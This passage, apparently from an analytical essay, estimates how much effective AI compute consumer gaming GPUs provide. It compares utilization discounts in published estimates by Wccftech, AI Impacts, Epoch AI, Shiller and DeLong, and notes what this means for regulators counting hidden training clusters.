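Owners can also run AI for themselves, which requires no enrollment. Suppose each of the ten million cards generates text for one user for an hour a day, at three-quarters of the speed its memory bandwidth allows. Averaged over the day, the cards then deliver the same compute as 320 H100s running at peak. A company could serve the same amount of text with about 4,200 H100s if the H100s ran batches at Bagpiper's 10 percent MFU for 77 percent of the day. This private use would yield about as much as the middle case yields in training.

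### How published estimates treat gaming cards

Most published totals either count consumer hardware at its full peak or leave it out. Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* reports a full-peak total from Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, who put the combined power of Fortnite players' hardware at up to 30 gigawatts. With 110 to 120 million players a month, that is about 260 watts each. Wccftech finds the arithmetic sound but doubts that the machines could ever deliver that much together. All of them would have to be running at once. If each player were on for an hour a day, the average would be 1.25 gigawatts, and the game would be using the hardware during that hour.

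In its 2023 estimate, AI Impacts discounted only for broken cards, assuming that GPUs last six years on average, give or take a year and a half. It did not account for how many hours the surviving cards ran. As a check, it calculated that training PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, would have used about 0.01 percent of the estimated total, which it found plausible. But this is a weak check, because a total ten times smaller would have given 0.1 percent, which is equally plausible.

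Epoch AI chooses not to track gaming cards in its chip counts, though it notes that some AI practitioners use them. It also leaves out chips for self-driving cars and treats sales of some weaker data-center cards, such as the L40, as zero. It counts data-center chips at their full peak performance, so its total of 20 million H100-equivalents needs a discount too. You estimates that only about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025, because new chips take around three months to install, or 12 million if installation takes six.

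*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) comes closer to arguing for a discount. It estimates how many AI systems with stable goals, personalities and similar traits could exist by 2050, and bases its hardware projections on data-center chips. Shiller concedes in a footnote that this probably underestimates total capacity, which would matter if people mostly ran such systems on their own devices. But Shiller argues that centralized hardware may still do the vast majority of the computing, because it is easier to use at a much higher rate.

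Shiller doesn't quantify the difference. The report's range of 0.001 to 10 percent of peak is the share of all computing capacity that digital minds might use, so it combines low utilization with competition from other programs. Shiller expects most capacity to go unused, and imagines people using the advanced chips in their phones once every five or ten minutes.

The most explicit discount is DeLong's guess that professionally run systems do 80 percent of the work with 4 percent of the capacity, which would mean they do 96 times as much work per unit of capacity as all other systems. The middle case of the fleet calculation above implies a factor of about 350. DeLong includes everything people do with their own computers, while the fleet calculation covers only outside use for AI, so the two factors are not directly comparable. Both also depend on a guess at their most important step.

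There are good arguments that discounts of this size are too large. Epoch AI considers unreliable and mismatched devices a solvable engineering problem, and expects that bandwidth won't limit training over the internet any time soon. It finds that the largest decentralized training projects grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, so a discount based on past volunteer projects could soon be out of date. It uses Folding@home and the Bitcoin network as reference points instead of discounting each device, and concludes that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

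However, better engineering would mainly raise utilization, which can improve the middle case by less than a factor of two. The amount of compute a project can gather matters more, and Epoch AI itself thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to gather as much as the leading AI companies this decade.

The discounts are wrong for someone who buys gaming cards to train models, because that buyer uses every card and can run them all day. At 70 percent MFU for 77 percent of the day, 100 RTX 5090s would train small models as fast as 33 H100s that deliver 35 percent of their peak, although the 5090s' combined BF16 peak equals that of only 21 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* happens to use the same exchange rate. A regulator worried about hidden clusters should therefore count such cards at close to their full BF16 peak, or even above it, if the models of concern are small enough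 to fit on them.
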